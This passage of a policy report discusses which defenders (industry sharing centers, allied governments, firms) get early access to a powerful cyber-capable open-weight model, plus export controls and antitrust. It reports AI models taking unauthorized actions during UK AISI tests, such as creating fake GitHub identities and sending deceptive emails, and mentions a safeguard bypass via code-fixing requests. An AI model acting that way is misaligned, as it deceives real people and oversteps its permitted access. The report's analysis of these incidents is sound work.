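However, an ISAC's nominations predictably favor its largest members, which pay the most and often supply the directors. Organizations outside the center have nobody to speak for them. A developer can reduce this bias by asking the center which suppliers' products would do the most damage if they failed. The center may then name a nonmember, such as a pump-controller maker, and that company could protect members and nonmembers alike.

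The developer also needs to limit the number of nominations. If 25 centers each nominated five organizations, and each of those 125 organizations had an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 72%. The developer should ask each center for one or two names and vet those organizations as it would any other candidate.

Public bodies may not need a nomination to get hosted access to a closed model, since OpenAI already offers Daybreak Blue to every public body it verifies.

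### Running the model for members

The center's second job would be to search members' software and settings on their behalf. It could do this through an account with the developer or with its own copy of the weights.

Holding the weights would require expensive chips and security at about RAND's SL3 level. FS-ISAC might be able to pay for that, but WaterISAC almost certainly couldn't. Neither would have time to set this up after hearing about a 30-day window. A center also has little reason to try, since hosted use allows nearly all the same work.

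Even hosted use would be a large change. In Health-ISAC's *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*, representatives of three sectors said that any use of AI had to preserve members' trust. Health-ISAC was considering using AI to speed up its alerts and help compile daily reports, tasks that don't require members to hand over source code or network diagrams. A center that held such material for hundreds of members would become one of the most attractive targets in its sector.

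The risk of a leak depends on how many people have access to the model. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a leak. If a center with 5,000 member organizations gives a login to one person at each, the chance of a leak is about 39%. If instead only 20 of the center's own analysts run the model, the chance is about 0.2%.

But at two working days per member, 20 analysts would get through only about 210 of the 5,000 members in a 30-day window, or roughly 4%. They would do better to examine the few products that most members share. A small team can cover a lot of code that way. In August 2026, FS-ISAC held a webinar on how the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organization in Project Glasswing, had used Mythos to scan a large code base with a few security experts (FS-ISAC's *EWS* (2026)).

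### Passing on findings and fixes

ISACs already pass on warnings, so the third job needs the fewest new skills, but it does require the developer's permission. When Project Glasswing began on April 7, 2026, a nondisclosure agreement barred partners from sharing their findings outside the program. JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, couldn't formally warn smaller banks using the same software. Anthropic lifted the restriction in mid-May, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Representative Josh Gottheimer had pressed for the change, arguing that a large organization with Mythos should be free to warn smaller ones that run the same systems.

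The restriction had lasted almost six weeks, longer than a 30-day window. An open-weight developer therefore needs to settle its sharing rules before admitting anyone. It should also require some sharing, because a partner that is allowed to share may still choose not to. TechTarget described Anthropic's new rule as leaving that decision to each partner.

A large membership makes timing important. If a center sends details of an unfixed flaw to 5,000 members and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is about 99%. Microsoft's early-warning program has only about 100 security firms and has still had a proven leak. A center should wait until a fix or a temporary block is ready before alerting all its members, and assume that attackers will see the alert soon afterward.

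Members lose little by waiting if they couldn't have repaired the flaw themselves. They often need help choosing among fixes. At the June panel, Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable described an infrastructure company that usually received two or three patches at a time from a security supplier in Glasswing. The supplier now had 50 patches, and the company could test only about three. It would have to make similar choices about patches for all its other software. Schwartz was relaying a conversation, so the numbers are only illustrative. An ISAC is well suited to this problem because if one hospital finds that a patch crashes an infusion pump, the center can warn hundreds of others before they install it.

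Passing on fixes is the only one of the three jobs that all three centers could start immediately. FS-ISAC could probably also nominate recipients and examine shared products. WaterISAC could suggest equipment makers as recipients, but its team is small, and a developer shouldn't ask it to run a model as well.

### OpenAI's pilot with MS-ISAC

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI and the Center for Internet Security announced a pilot that is the closest thing to a test of an ISAC's role. The pilot is part of OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak commitment. It will last six months, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so it would end in about March 2027 at the earliest.

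OpenAI supplies Daybreak access, guided training and hands-on help to a first group of public-sector and water-system defenders. These defenders use the models to find flaws, confirm them, decide which matter most and organize repairs. The Center for Internet Security (2026) plans to include organizations of different sizes, regions and levels of skill, some of them MS-ISAC members, and to publish guidance and lessons afterward. Neither organization gave the number of participants in its announcement or had published results by early December.

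In this arrangement, OpenAI hosts the models, while MS-ISAC contributes its contacts and its knowledge of local government. This avoids the equipment and security problems of having a center run the model, but it doesn't solve the staffing problem. Tyler Scarlotta of the Center for Internet Security told StateScoop that a city or county may have a single employee for all its computing or security work.

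The announcements mention no comparison group. Without one, it will be hard to tell whether participants fixed more because of the model or because experts were helping them. The most useful results would be the number of flaws each participant fixed, the staff hours this took and how many of those flaws a public model would have found. Six months of help with a closed model also can't show what the same organizations could do in 30 days. Still, participants will finish the pilot with accounts, training and probably an approved process for uploading data. An open-weight developer could invite a few of them and avoid much of the delay that used up the hypothetical water utility's month.

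### The AI-ISAC so far

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, recommended that DHS create and run an AI-ISAC to share information about AI security threats across infrastructure sectors. DHS was to work with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and CAISI, the government's AI testing center. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC not tied to a sector.

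Six months later, on February 3, 2026, senior CISA official Nick Andersen told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" on the AI-ISAC was still going through the government, with several options open and no timeline (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)). He wanted to avoid a government body that ran parallel to industry's own efforts, according to CyberScoop's *What's next for DHS's forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel*.

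By June the executive order had added a clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle. Schwartz told the panel that officials had described the AI-ISAC and the clearinghouse so generally that the two could conflict or be the same thing. He also said DHS's role had worried companies, because private industry had created almost all the successful ISACs.

No launch or membership rules for the proposed AI-ISAC had been reported by early December 2026. Cybersecurity Dive expected AI companies to use the center to exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert infrastructure operators. That suggests AI developers would be the core members, but it is unclear whether a small open-weight developer, a foreign company or a water utility could join. A separate private organization already calls itself AI ISAC. Its newly appointed director, Sidney Pearl, appeared on the podcast Redefining CyberSecurity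 before the federal proposal.

### Would a new center duplicate the old ones?

Supporters of an AI-ISAC note that AI companies have no recognized sector of their own. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that this leaves them without the formal channels other sectors have. It also points to threats that ordinary security bodies weren't designed for, such as attackers corrupting a model's training data or copying its abilities by training another model on its answers (distillation). Since a few companies supply the models that everyone else builds on, a weakness in one can spread widely. ARI wants the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, which would go further than creating an AI-ISAC. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) proposes another body, an AI threat fusion center.

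IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's center, objected to the proposed AI-ISAC soon after the Action Plan came out. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing. Sector centers already discuss AI threats and exchange warnings through their national council. The government can already send them any intelligence it has about AI attacks. IT-ISAC has an interest in keeping this work, but CISA had also published a guide to sharing AI security information with the government six months before the plan (CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025)).

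The objection is convincing for attacks that use AI against hospitals or banks, because those defenders need advice that fits their own equipment. It is weaker for attacks on the models themselves, such as distillation, because a rival AI developer can check its logs for the accounts involved, while a hospital can do little with the warning. Kate Charlet of Google told the June panel that an AI-ISAC could discuss distillation while sector centers continued to handle threats to their own members.

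Early access would give developers something similar to share. Suppose two developers admit the same security firm, and one cancels the firm's access after finding that an employee has sold a login. The other developer would need to know that day. Gold Eagle collects information about software flaws, and White House cyber director Sean Cairncross said the group includes open-source AI developers but didn't name them (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)). Warnings about recipients are a different kind of information, and an AI-ISAC would be a natural place to share them. For now, a developer can ask each recipient to agree in advance that the developer may tell other developers if it withdraws the recipient's access because of misuse or a leak.

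## Allied governments

When a developer posts an open-weight model, attackers in every country can download it the same day, so foreign governments have the same reason as US agencies to want a head start. None has publicly reported receiving an open-weight model's weights before release. The closest evidence comes from closed models, mainly Mythos, and from a secret flaw in computer chips, so an open-weight developer has to reason by analogy.

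### What allies would do with early access

Allied governments have a better claim to early access when they use software that nobody else will search for vulnerabilities, such as a tax system written for a government's own use or pump controllers from a local maker that a US developer has never heard of. Running the same operating systems, browsers and cloud services as the United States is a weak reason on its own to give them early access, because when Microsoft fixes Windows, German ministries can install the fix too.

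In spring 2026, European officials made two complaints about Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Next Web. One was that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments rely on, but no European institution could see the findings. The other, from Germany's central bank, was that European banks couldn't realistically test their defenses against an attacker with Mythos unless they had it too. A developer can address the first complaint by sharing findings and fixes, but the second requires giving banks access to the model.

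Attacks on foreign networks can also spread to American companies. In June 2017, attackers hid malicious code in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used. The resulting attack, NotPetya, spread to multinational companies, including Merck and FedEx, and did about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. An AI developer that ranked software makers by their importance to the United States would have left out M.E.Doc's publisher. Early access might not have stopped NotPetya, since the attackers had broken into the publisher's update system. But Ukrainian officials were better placed than American ones to know how many companies depended on the program.

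### Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

Foreign testers can also help, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the main example. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's 32-step simulated break-in to a corporate network. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial systems.

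A month later, a newer version finished the corporate break-in in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). An early test can therefore understate what a model will be able to do by release, so an open-weight developer should give testers the version it plans to publish.

Testing a model is different from using it to defend a network. AISI's staff built their own targets and measured how far the model got. The targets had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. A defender has to run the model on software in real use and then get the flaws fixed, which AISI's tests did not do. After the tests, AISI advised organizations to install updates, control logins and keep logs, and referred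 them to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In Britain, AISI is therefore a candidate for access before the window opens, and the NCSC is a candidate for access during it.

Foreign testers plausibly find problems that domestic ones miss, but there is little public evidence either way. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that AISI, the US government and several private groups tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, but it doesn't break down the findings by tester.

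Testers can also do harm. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during AISI tests in July. These included creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. The tests exposed behavior that developers would want to know about before release, but they should ask any tester how it will isolate the model.

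### The risks of sharing abroad

Each government given access adds people who could leak the model or its findings, and some agencies answer to several governments. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a management board with a member from each of the 27 EU countries, so a developer should ask which findings those countries would see before giving ENISA access. UC Today's *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears* describes a planned briefing for the Financial Stability Board, whose members include officials from China and Saudi Arabia. Giving the board a general warning is reasonable, but a list of unfixed flaws would reach governments to which a US developer would never give the model.

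A developer can sue a company that breaks a secrecy agreement, but foreign governments are often immune from such suits.

Export rules can affect hosted use of a model as well as its weights, because the model's answers may contain controlled technical information, as Just Security points out. US export rules generally exclude software and information that anyone can obtain, which helps open-weight developers once they publish. That exclusion may not cover a private copy sent to a foreign ministry three weeks before release.

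Allied governments may use the model for spying too. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic spying agency. Australia, Canada and New Zealand also place their national cyber-defense centers inside spying agencies. These four countries and the United States make up the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. Giving the weights to America's closest intelligence partners therefore creates the same conflict of interest that makes the NSA a difficult recipient. In 2018, GCHQ published its procedure for deciding which flaws to disclose. GCHQ says its starting position is normally to disclose a flaw, but outsiders can't check how often it does.

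Germany and France keep cyber defense outside their intelligence agencies. Germany's cyber-defense agency, BSI, belongs to the interior ministry, and France's, ANSSI, reports to the prime minister's office. Either could still tell an intelligence agency about a flaw.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel and other chipmakers about flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, that let a program read data it shouldn't be able to see. Nearly every modern computer had at least one of them. Chipmakers, operating-system makers and cloud companies worked on fixes in secret for seven months. They planned to announce the flaws on January 9, 2018, but outsiders noticed unexplained changes in Linux's public code, and the companies had to announce them on January 3.

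Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told some customers about the flaws in advance, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US government. Intel said it had planned to tell officials before the original disclosure date. US senators worried that the Chinese government had learned of the flaws through those companies, though nobody has shown that it did.

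Intel had a defensive reason for its choices. Lenovo had to update the computers it made, and Alibaba ran a large cloud service, while the US government couldn't repair Intel's chips. But officials and public advisers also needed time to prepare. The CERT Coordination Center, a federally funded group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes security advice, had no warning. In its first notice, it wrote that fully removing the flaws required replacing the processor, but it soon changed its advice to installing updates.

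A developer should therefore admit companies that can make repairs, wherever they are based, subject to the same checks on leaks. It should also give governments at least a few days' notice of the release. Notice is much easier to give than access, because a government can prepare its advice without using the model.

### Who got Mythos in spring 2026

Britain was ahead of the euro area at first. Anthropic briefed the Bank of England but gave the European Central Bank no equivalent briefing, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026). On April 16, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quoted an Anthropic executive who expected to give UK financial institutions access within days. It is unclear whether that happened. On May 8, S&P Global reported that euro-area banks still had no access and that the Bank of England wouldn't comment on British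 banks' access. By then, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of New York Mellon had joined JPMorganChase in using the model.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider* (2026) reported on June 1 that ENISA was to be the first EU body with access to Mythos. The report came almost eight weeks after Project Glasswing began, so a 30-day window would have closed well before then.

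The next day, Anthropic announced its expansion to more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of countries that includes Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Many of the new partners were companies or nonprofits that maintain widely used code, so a country could be on the list without its government having access.

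### The June directive and its reversal

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department interrupted this expansion with export controls. It told Anthropic in a letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside" the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first US export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train it. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

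The reason for the order is disputed. Anthropic understood that officials had learned Fable's safeguards could be bypassed, mainly by asking it to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The company said the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, some people blamed the order on Anthropic sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. If they were right, every other recipient lost access because Anthropic had shared the model with one foreign company.

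On June 26, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organizations. Four days later, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including the rule that treats giving access to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), 18 days passed between the first order and the last letter. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, among other conditions.

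Foreign defenders waited longer to regain access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners. The EU had lost access within days of being offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). In early July, Chatham House could only presume that the EU would get it back.

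Eighteen days is more than half of a 30-day window. An open-weight developer that received such an order would have to cut off hosted access for foreign governments and for foreign staff at US companies. It should know exactly who is using the model so that it doesn't have to cut off everyone. The order might also block publication of the weights, since foreigners could download them.

The best argument for giving allies the weights early is that an ally with its own copy could keep working if access were interrupted. US officials would probably object for the same reason. War on the Rocks warned that unpredictable interruptions push foreign governments toward Chinese models. A US open-weight model reduces that danger once it is public, because nobody can then withdraw it.

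### The September request and the secret framework

The dispute resumed in September over testing. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic didn't give AISI Mythos 5.1, which it had released only to US organizations. British defenders therefore had neither the model nor AISI's assessment of it.

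The administration had reversed the request by October 11, allowing US developers to share models with AISI before release again, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The report was about testing and didn't settle whether foreign cyber-defense agencies could have early access.

It is also not known whether the August framework limits sharing with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed this as unresolved on October 13 because the administration hadn't published the text. The official's remark in September suggests that a US-first policy existed, whether or not it was part of the framework. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, so no known rule in it stops their developers from giving an ally early access, but officials will probably still ask a US developer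 to wait.

### Which allies to admit

A developer can limit the list by country, by type of agency or both. Suppose that each agency has an independent 1% chance of causing a leak during the window, and that a broad list includes a cyber-defense agency, a central bank and a defense ministry from each country:

| Who gets access | Recipients | Chance of any leak | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
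| Three agencies in each of the four other Five Eyes countries | 12 | 11% | Long experience of sharing secrets | Defense and spying overlap, and Germany, France and Japan are left out |
| Three agencies in each of 15 allied countries | 45 | 36% | Reaches the most government software | Security varies and many recipients need vetting |
| One cyber-defense agency in each of 15 allied countries | 15 | 14% | Puts one body in charge of each country's findings | Some agencies can advise but can't order repairs |

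Inviting only cyber-defense agencies is the best starting point because it covers many countries without admitting every ministry that asks. The developer should then limit hosted access to agencies that can name the software they will search for flaws and the people who will fix it. The other agencies can receive findings. The developer should also require agencies with access to report flaws in commercial software to the maker promptly, as it would require of the NSA.

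Foreign companies don't need to go through their governments to receive weights. Siemens and Hitachi make equipment that operators use in many countries, so a developer should judge them by the same standards as US manufacturers. Admitting them would provide much of the benefit of admitting allied governments, with fewer conflicts of interest.

Governments may eventually agree on a common list. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) describes Sam Altman's proposal that Western governments adopt shared AI standards in return for shared access, perhaps starting with the G7. That could make access more predictable, but the G7 leaves out Australia and South Korea. European leaders met President Trump and AI companies at the G7 summit in June, but they didn't discuss the export directive or reach any firm conclusions, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

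### Developers outside the United States

Chinese and European developers have published little about early access for defenders, so predicting whom they would admit first is partly guesswork. A French developer such as Mistral would probably begin with ANSSI and large European technology companies such as SAP and Siemens. But if it ranked candidates only by how many people each could protect, Microsoft, Apple and Google would come near the top.

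EU law doesn't require developers to give defenders access to model weights before public release. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them with help from outside experts. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is also a regulator. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft, even if they plan to publish the weights. An early-access window could be one way to reduce those risks, but the Act doesn't specify which defenders to admit.

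Since September 2026, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required makers to report flaws in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting them. This requirement usually wouldn't cover a flaw that only an unreleased model had found, because attackers wouldn't be exploiting that flaw yet.

A Chinese developer would probably give early access first to domestic cloud companies, device makers and security firms, along with state agencies. China's 2021 rules on reporting security flaws forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. The developer could report a flaw in Windows to Microsoft, but not to a US security vendor or an allied government. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require security assessments for some public services, but they don't require early access for defenders.

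Leaving out foreign makers would also leave Chinese users exposed, since many of them use Windows, iPhones and Android phones. But those makers would find it hard to accept hosted access, which is normally the safer choice. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organizations to assist state intelligence work, so Microsoft would have good reason not to upload Windows code to a Chinese company's servers. The developer could send Microsoft the weights and accept the added leak risk, or ask a cloud company that both sides trust to host the model outside China.

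## Fairness to firms left off the list

Any list of recipients short enough to be safe leaves out thousands of companies, many of which compete with a recipient. They have three different complaints:

- Security vendors left out must compete with rivals that built products on the model first.
- Ordinary companies stay exposed while their competitors fix their systems.
- The developer may hand its weights to companies that also build AI, which could copy or study them.

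Most of the evidence concerns hosted use of closed models, so it applies to an open-weight release only by analogy.

### What excluded companies stand to lose

In June 2026, security vendors were "scrambling for access" to the strongest models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Madhavi Singh pointed out in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, that Project Glasswing included CrowdStrike but left out smaller security firms.

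Being early helps with sales. Nikesh Arora, who runs the Glasswing launch partner Palo Alto Networks, said he had tried for eight years to interest chief executives in security and that Mythos had finally done it, according to Constellation Research's *Cybersecurity vendors ride Mythos-inspired spending wave*. In CRN's *CrowdStrike Providing Massive ‘Benefit’ To Partners With Access To Frontier AI Models*, CrowdStrike's technology chief was promoting an AI project that couldn't use Mythos. He predicted that companies joining such projects early would lead the conversations with customers, but because his project lacked Mythos, his remark is weak evidence about the value of exclusive access.

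There seems to be no public case of a vendor losing a customer because a rival had Mythos first. Axios left open whether companies with access would build products that others couldn't match. CRN's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Won’t ‘Reshape Cybersecurity’* argued that most of what vendors do, such as protecting devices, networks and logins, isn't directly related to what Mythos does well. The complaint of unfairness is most persuasive for small firms whose main business is finding flaws.

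Among ordinary companies, European banks are the clearest case. On April 21, 2026, when a few US banks had Mythos and European banks didn't, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions" (Koranyi, *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos*). Nagel was warning of a risk, and Koranyi gives no example of a bank that had lost business.

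With an open-weight model, an excluded company is in danger mainly after public release, when attackers get the model too. Suppose two banks each need 40 days with the model to find and fix the serious flaws in their own code. If one gets the model 30 days before release, it is exposed for 10 days after release, while the other is exposed for 40. Without early access, both would be exposed for 40 days. Giving one bank early access therefore makes the other the easier of the two to attack, though it doesn't lengthen the other's exposure.

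Singh argues similarly that Google could secure its own browser before rivals had the chance to secure theirs. How much this hurts a rival depends partly on whose code it uses. Brave and Opera can adopt many of Google's fixes because they build on Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome, but a browser with its own engine can't.

The worry about copying applies to several Glasswing launch partners, since Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all build AI models. However, they could study only Mythos' answers, not its weights.

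DeepSeek's V4 is a closer case, because DeepSeek later published the weights. DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers several weeks' early access but left out Nvidia and AMD, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia* (2026). The early access was meant to make V4 run well on Chinese chips, not to defend anyone's systems. Huawei also develops its own Pangu models, so it could have learned from V4, but Reuters didn't report that Huawei had copied anything.

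Once a developer publishes the weights, every competitor can study them, so copying is a concern only in the few weeks before release. But in those weeks, a rival with the weights could prepare an improved version or a cheaper hosting service and launch it on release day. Giving AI companies hosted access instead of the weights removes most of that advantage, and the developer's terms can forbid them to train models on the model's answers.

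### The R Street argument and the developers' reply

The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favors free markets, makes the broadest case against selective access. It argues that tiered access "picks winners and losers" and that Glasswing "heavily favored" larger, well-known companies. It adds that many of the defenders OpenAI chose for GPT-5.5-Cyber were already in Glasswing. R Street expects companies competing for approval to move money from research to lawyers and lobbyists, which large companies can afford more easily than startups.

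Axios reported that organizations had spent two months pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which is some evidence of such lobbying. The overlap between the two lists is weaker evidence, because two developers looking for the makers of widely used software would choose many of the same companies even if neither cared about fame. R Street doesn't count the small companies that either developer turned down.

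R Street also argues that restricting access achieves little, because published models can already do much of the same work. Its main example is a test by Aisle, a startup that repairs software flaws. Aisle ran eight inexpensive open-weight models on code where Mythos had found a serious flaw, and all eight detected it. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* adds that Vidoc, another security firm, got results comparable to Mythos's from older open-weight models. But Aisle gave its models the relevant code, which is a much easier test than searching a whole operating system.

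Each of the two arguments weakens the other. If published models are about as good as the restricted one, excluded companies have lost little. If the restricted model is much better, they have lost more, but releasing it immediately would also help attackers more. R Street is therefore right about an open-weight model only if defenders would get no head start.

The developers reply that giving early access to a few widely used suppliers protects the most people, which is roughly how Anthropic justified its choice of partners. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) called it "sensible" to concentrate early access among the largest software vendors, because language models do best on widely used software, which resembles the code they were trained on. That support carries some weight because Schneier is otherwise skeptical of Anthropic's claims about Mythos.

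Anthropic doesn't argue that the list should stay short. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and in October it let security teams apply for three tiers of access. The list may also have been shorter than Anthropic wanted. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed expanding Glasswing from about 50 organizations to about 120 in April.

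The developers' reply is a good reason to admit Microsoft or Google, but it doesn't justify every benefit that comes with admission. A useful test is whether users would be less safe if the recipient had to give up a particular advantage:

| Advantage for the recipient | Would users be less safe without it? |
|---|---|
| Fixing its own products before release | Yes |
| Writing rules that block attacks on existing customers | Yes |
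| Training staff to use the model | Partly, since skilled staff fix more flaws but also help the company sell |
| Having a new security product ready on release day | Partly, since customers get protection sooner but also have a reason to choose this vendor |
| Free use of the model | Yes for a volunteer project, no for a rich company |
| Advertising that the developer chose it | No |
| Having a hosting service ready on release day | No |
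| Training its own AI on the model's answers | No |

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing participants, some of which are among the world's richest companies and could have paid for their own usage. The credits would have made more difference to small recipients, which gain little from a place on the list if they can't afford to run the model.

Choosing by reach also strengthens companies that are already large, because the number of people a supplier protects depends heavily on its market share. Just Security expects that many excluded organizations may move to services run by a few trusted companies with advance access. The excluded organizations' networks might become safer, but the trusted companies would gain customers and more of the world's data would depend on them.

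### When a shared list breaks competition law

US law usually lets a developer choose who receives its weights. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so it doesn't cover a company acting alone. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the Supreme Court confirmed that a company is generally free to decide whom it deals with, although a monopolist has somewhat less freedom.

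The legal risk rises if recipients help decide who is on the list. Suppose three security vendors and the developer agree to keep out a fourth vendor. That could be a group boycott, in which competitors jointly deny a rival something it needs. Courts condemn some group boycotts without weighing their benefits, but in NYNEX v. Discon (1998) the Supreme Court limited that treatment to agreements among direct competitors. In other cases, courts apply the "rule of reason", comparing the harm to competition with the benefits and asking whether a less restrictive arrangement would have worked.

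In Associated Press v. United States (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against a news cooperative whose bylaws let members obstruct applications from their competitors. The cooperative could still choose its members, but it could no longer consider whether an applicant would compete with an existing member. A developer's criteria for choosing defenders should follow the same rule.

Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985) concerned a buying cooperative that expelled an office-supply retailer without a hearing. The Court held that the expulsion wasn't automatically illegal because the retailer hadn't shown that the cooperative had market power or exclusive control of something essential to competing. An unreleased model might count as essential if nothing comparable were available, but a court would be less likely to think so if published models could do most of the same tasks.

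Singh argues that Glasswing is clearly joint action and could be illegal, both because it excludes rivals and because its members share information with one another. This is one writer's opinion, and each partner's agreement with Anthropic to use Mythos doesn't show that the partners agreed among themselves to exclude anyone. If Anthropic alone chose the partners, the argument that they boycotted rivals is much weaker.

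Published, objective criteria help a developer show that it chose recipients for their defensive value, and make it harder for a recipient to have a rival quietly excluded. But they don't guarantee that a list is lawful. For example, a requirement of "at least one billion users" is objective, but it would shut out every new competitor. The criteria also need to match the defensive purpose, and the developer has to apply them even to firms it favors.

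The law protects sharing findings more clearly than choosing recipients. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, while it remains in force, lets companies exchange information about threats and defenses without breaking antitrust law, but it expressly doesn't permit boycotts. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully share about rivals using their models' answers to copy those models, according to an April 2026 Bloomberg report cited by ICLE, a US research center on law and economics.

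Official guidance is limited because the Justice Department (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. DOJ and FTC (2026) acknowledged that the withdrawal had left industry "without guidance". In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidance should cover, and the FTC listed data sharing and conditional dealing with competitors among the possible topics. A top US official later said enforcers needed to hear more about AI safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

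No court appears to have ruled on selective early access to an AI model. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the closest case, filed on September 18, 2026, which accuses the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. One developer's 30-day window is very different from that, but an agreement between two rivals to hold back their models for the same 30 days would be uncomfortably similar, so each developer should set its own dates.

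O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the government approved the list for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such approval doesn't settle whether a list violates antitrust law, because Executive Order 14409 contains no antitrust exemption. Under Section 5(c), the order also creates no enforceable rights, so an excluded company can't sue under it to get onto a list.

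A developer that wants competitors to help choose recipients can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Singh notes that the department issued several such letters quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A letter makes enforcement less likely but doesn't rule it out, and it doesn't stop private companies from suing. A simpler option is for the developer to take nominations from recipients and make every decision itself.

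### Which remedies would help

The developer should start by publishing its selection criteria, which takes little effort. Unknown companies can then see whether they qualify, and a rejected company has something specific to dispute. The developer should also publish how it ranks the companies that meet the criteria, since a preference for familiar names is most likely to enter at that stage.

Appeals have to be quick, because a company that wins after two weeks gets at most 16 days of a 30-day window. Someone who didn't make the original decision should answer within two or three working days. The developer should correct factual mistakes, such as overlooking a widely used product, without reopening the whole ranking. A full hearing would take too long, and the 1985 ruling suggests that the lack of one wouldn't by itself make an exclusion illegal.

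Reserving places for small firms addresses R Street's complaint. Suppose the developer sets aside 10 of 50 places for companies below a certain size and draws lots among those that pass the security and capacity tests. If the small firms are as careful as the companies they replace, the risk of a leak doesn't change. Adding ten places to a list of 40 would instead raise that risk from about 33% to 39%, assuming an independent 1% chance for each recipient. Reserving places means losing the work that ten larger companies would have done. That loss is smallest when those companies already use an equally strong closed model.

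A ban on commercial use during the window can remove several of the by-products in the table. It should cover advertising, new products, hosting services and training other models, but still let vendors protect existing customers. The developer can check its logs for some violations if it hosts the model, but it mostly has to trust recipients who hold the weights. Employees will also remember what they learned, so the ban reduces the advantage without eliminating it.

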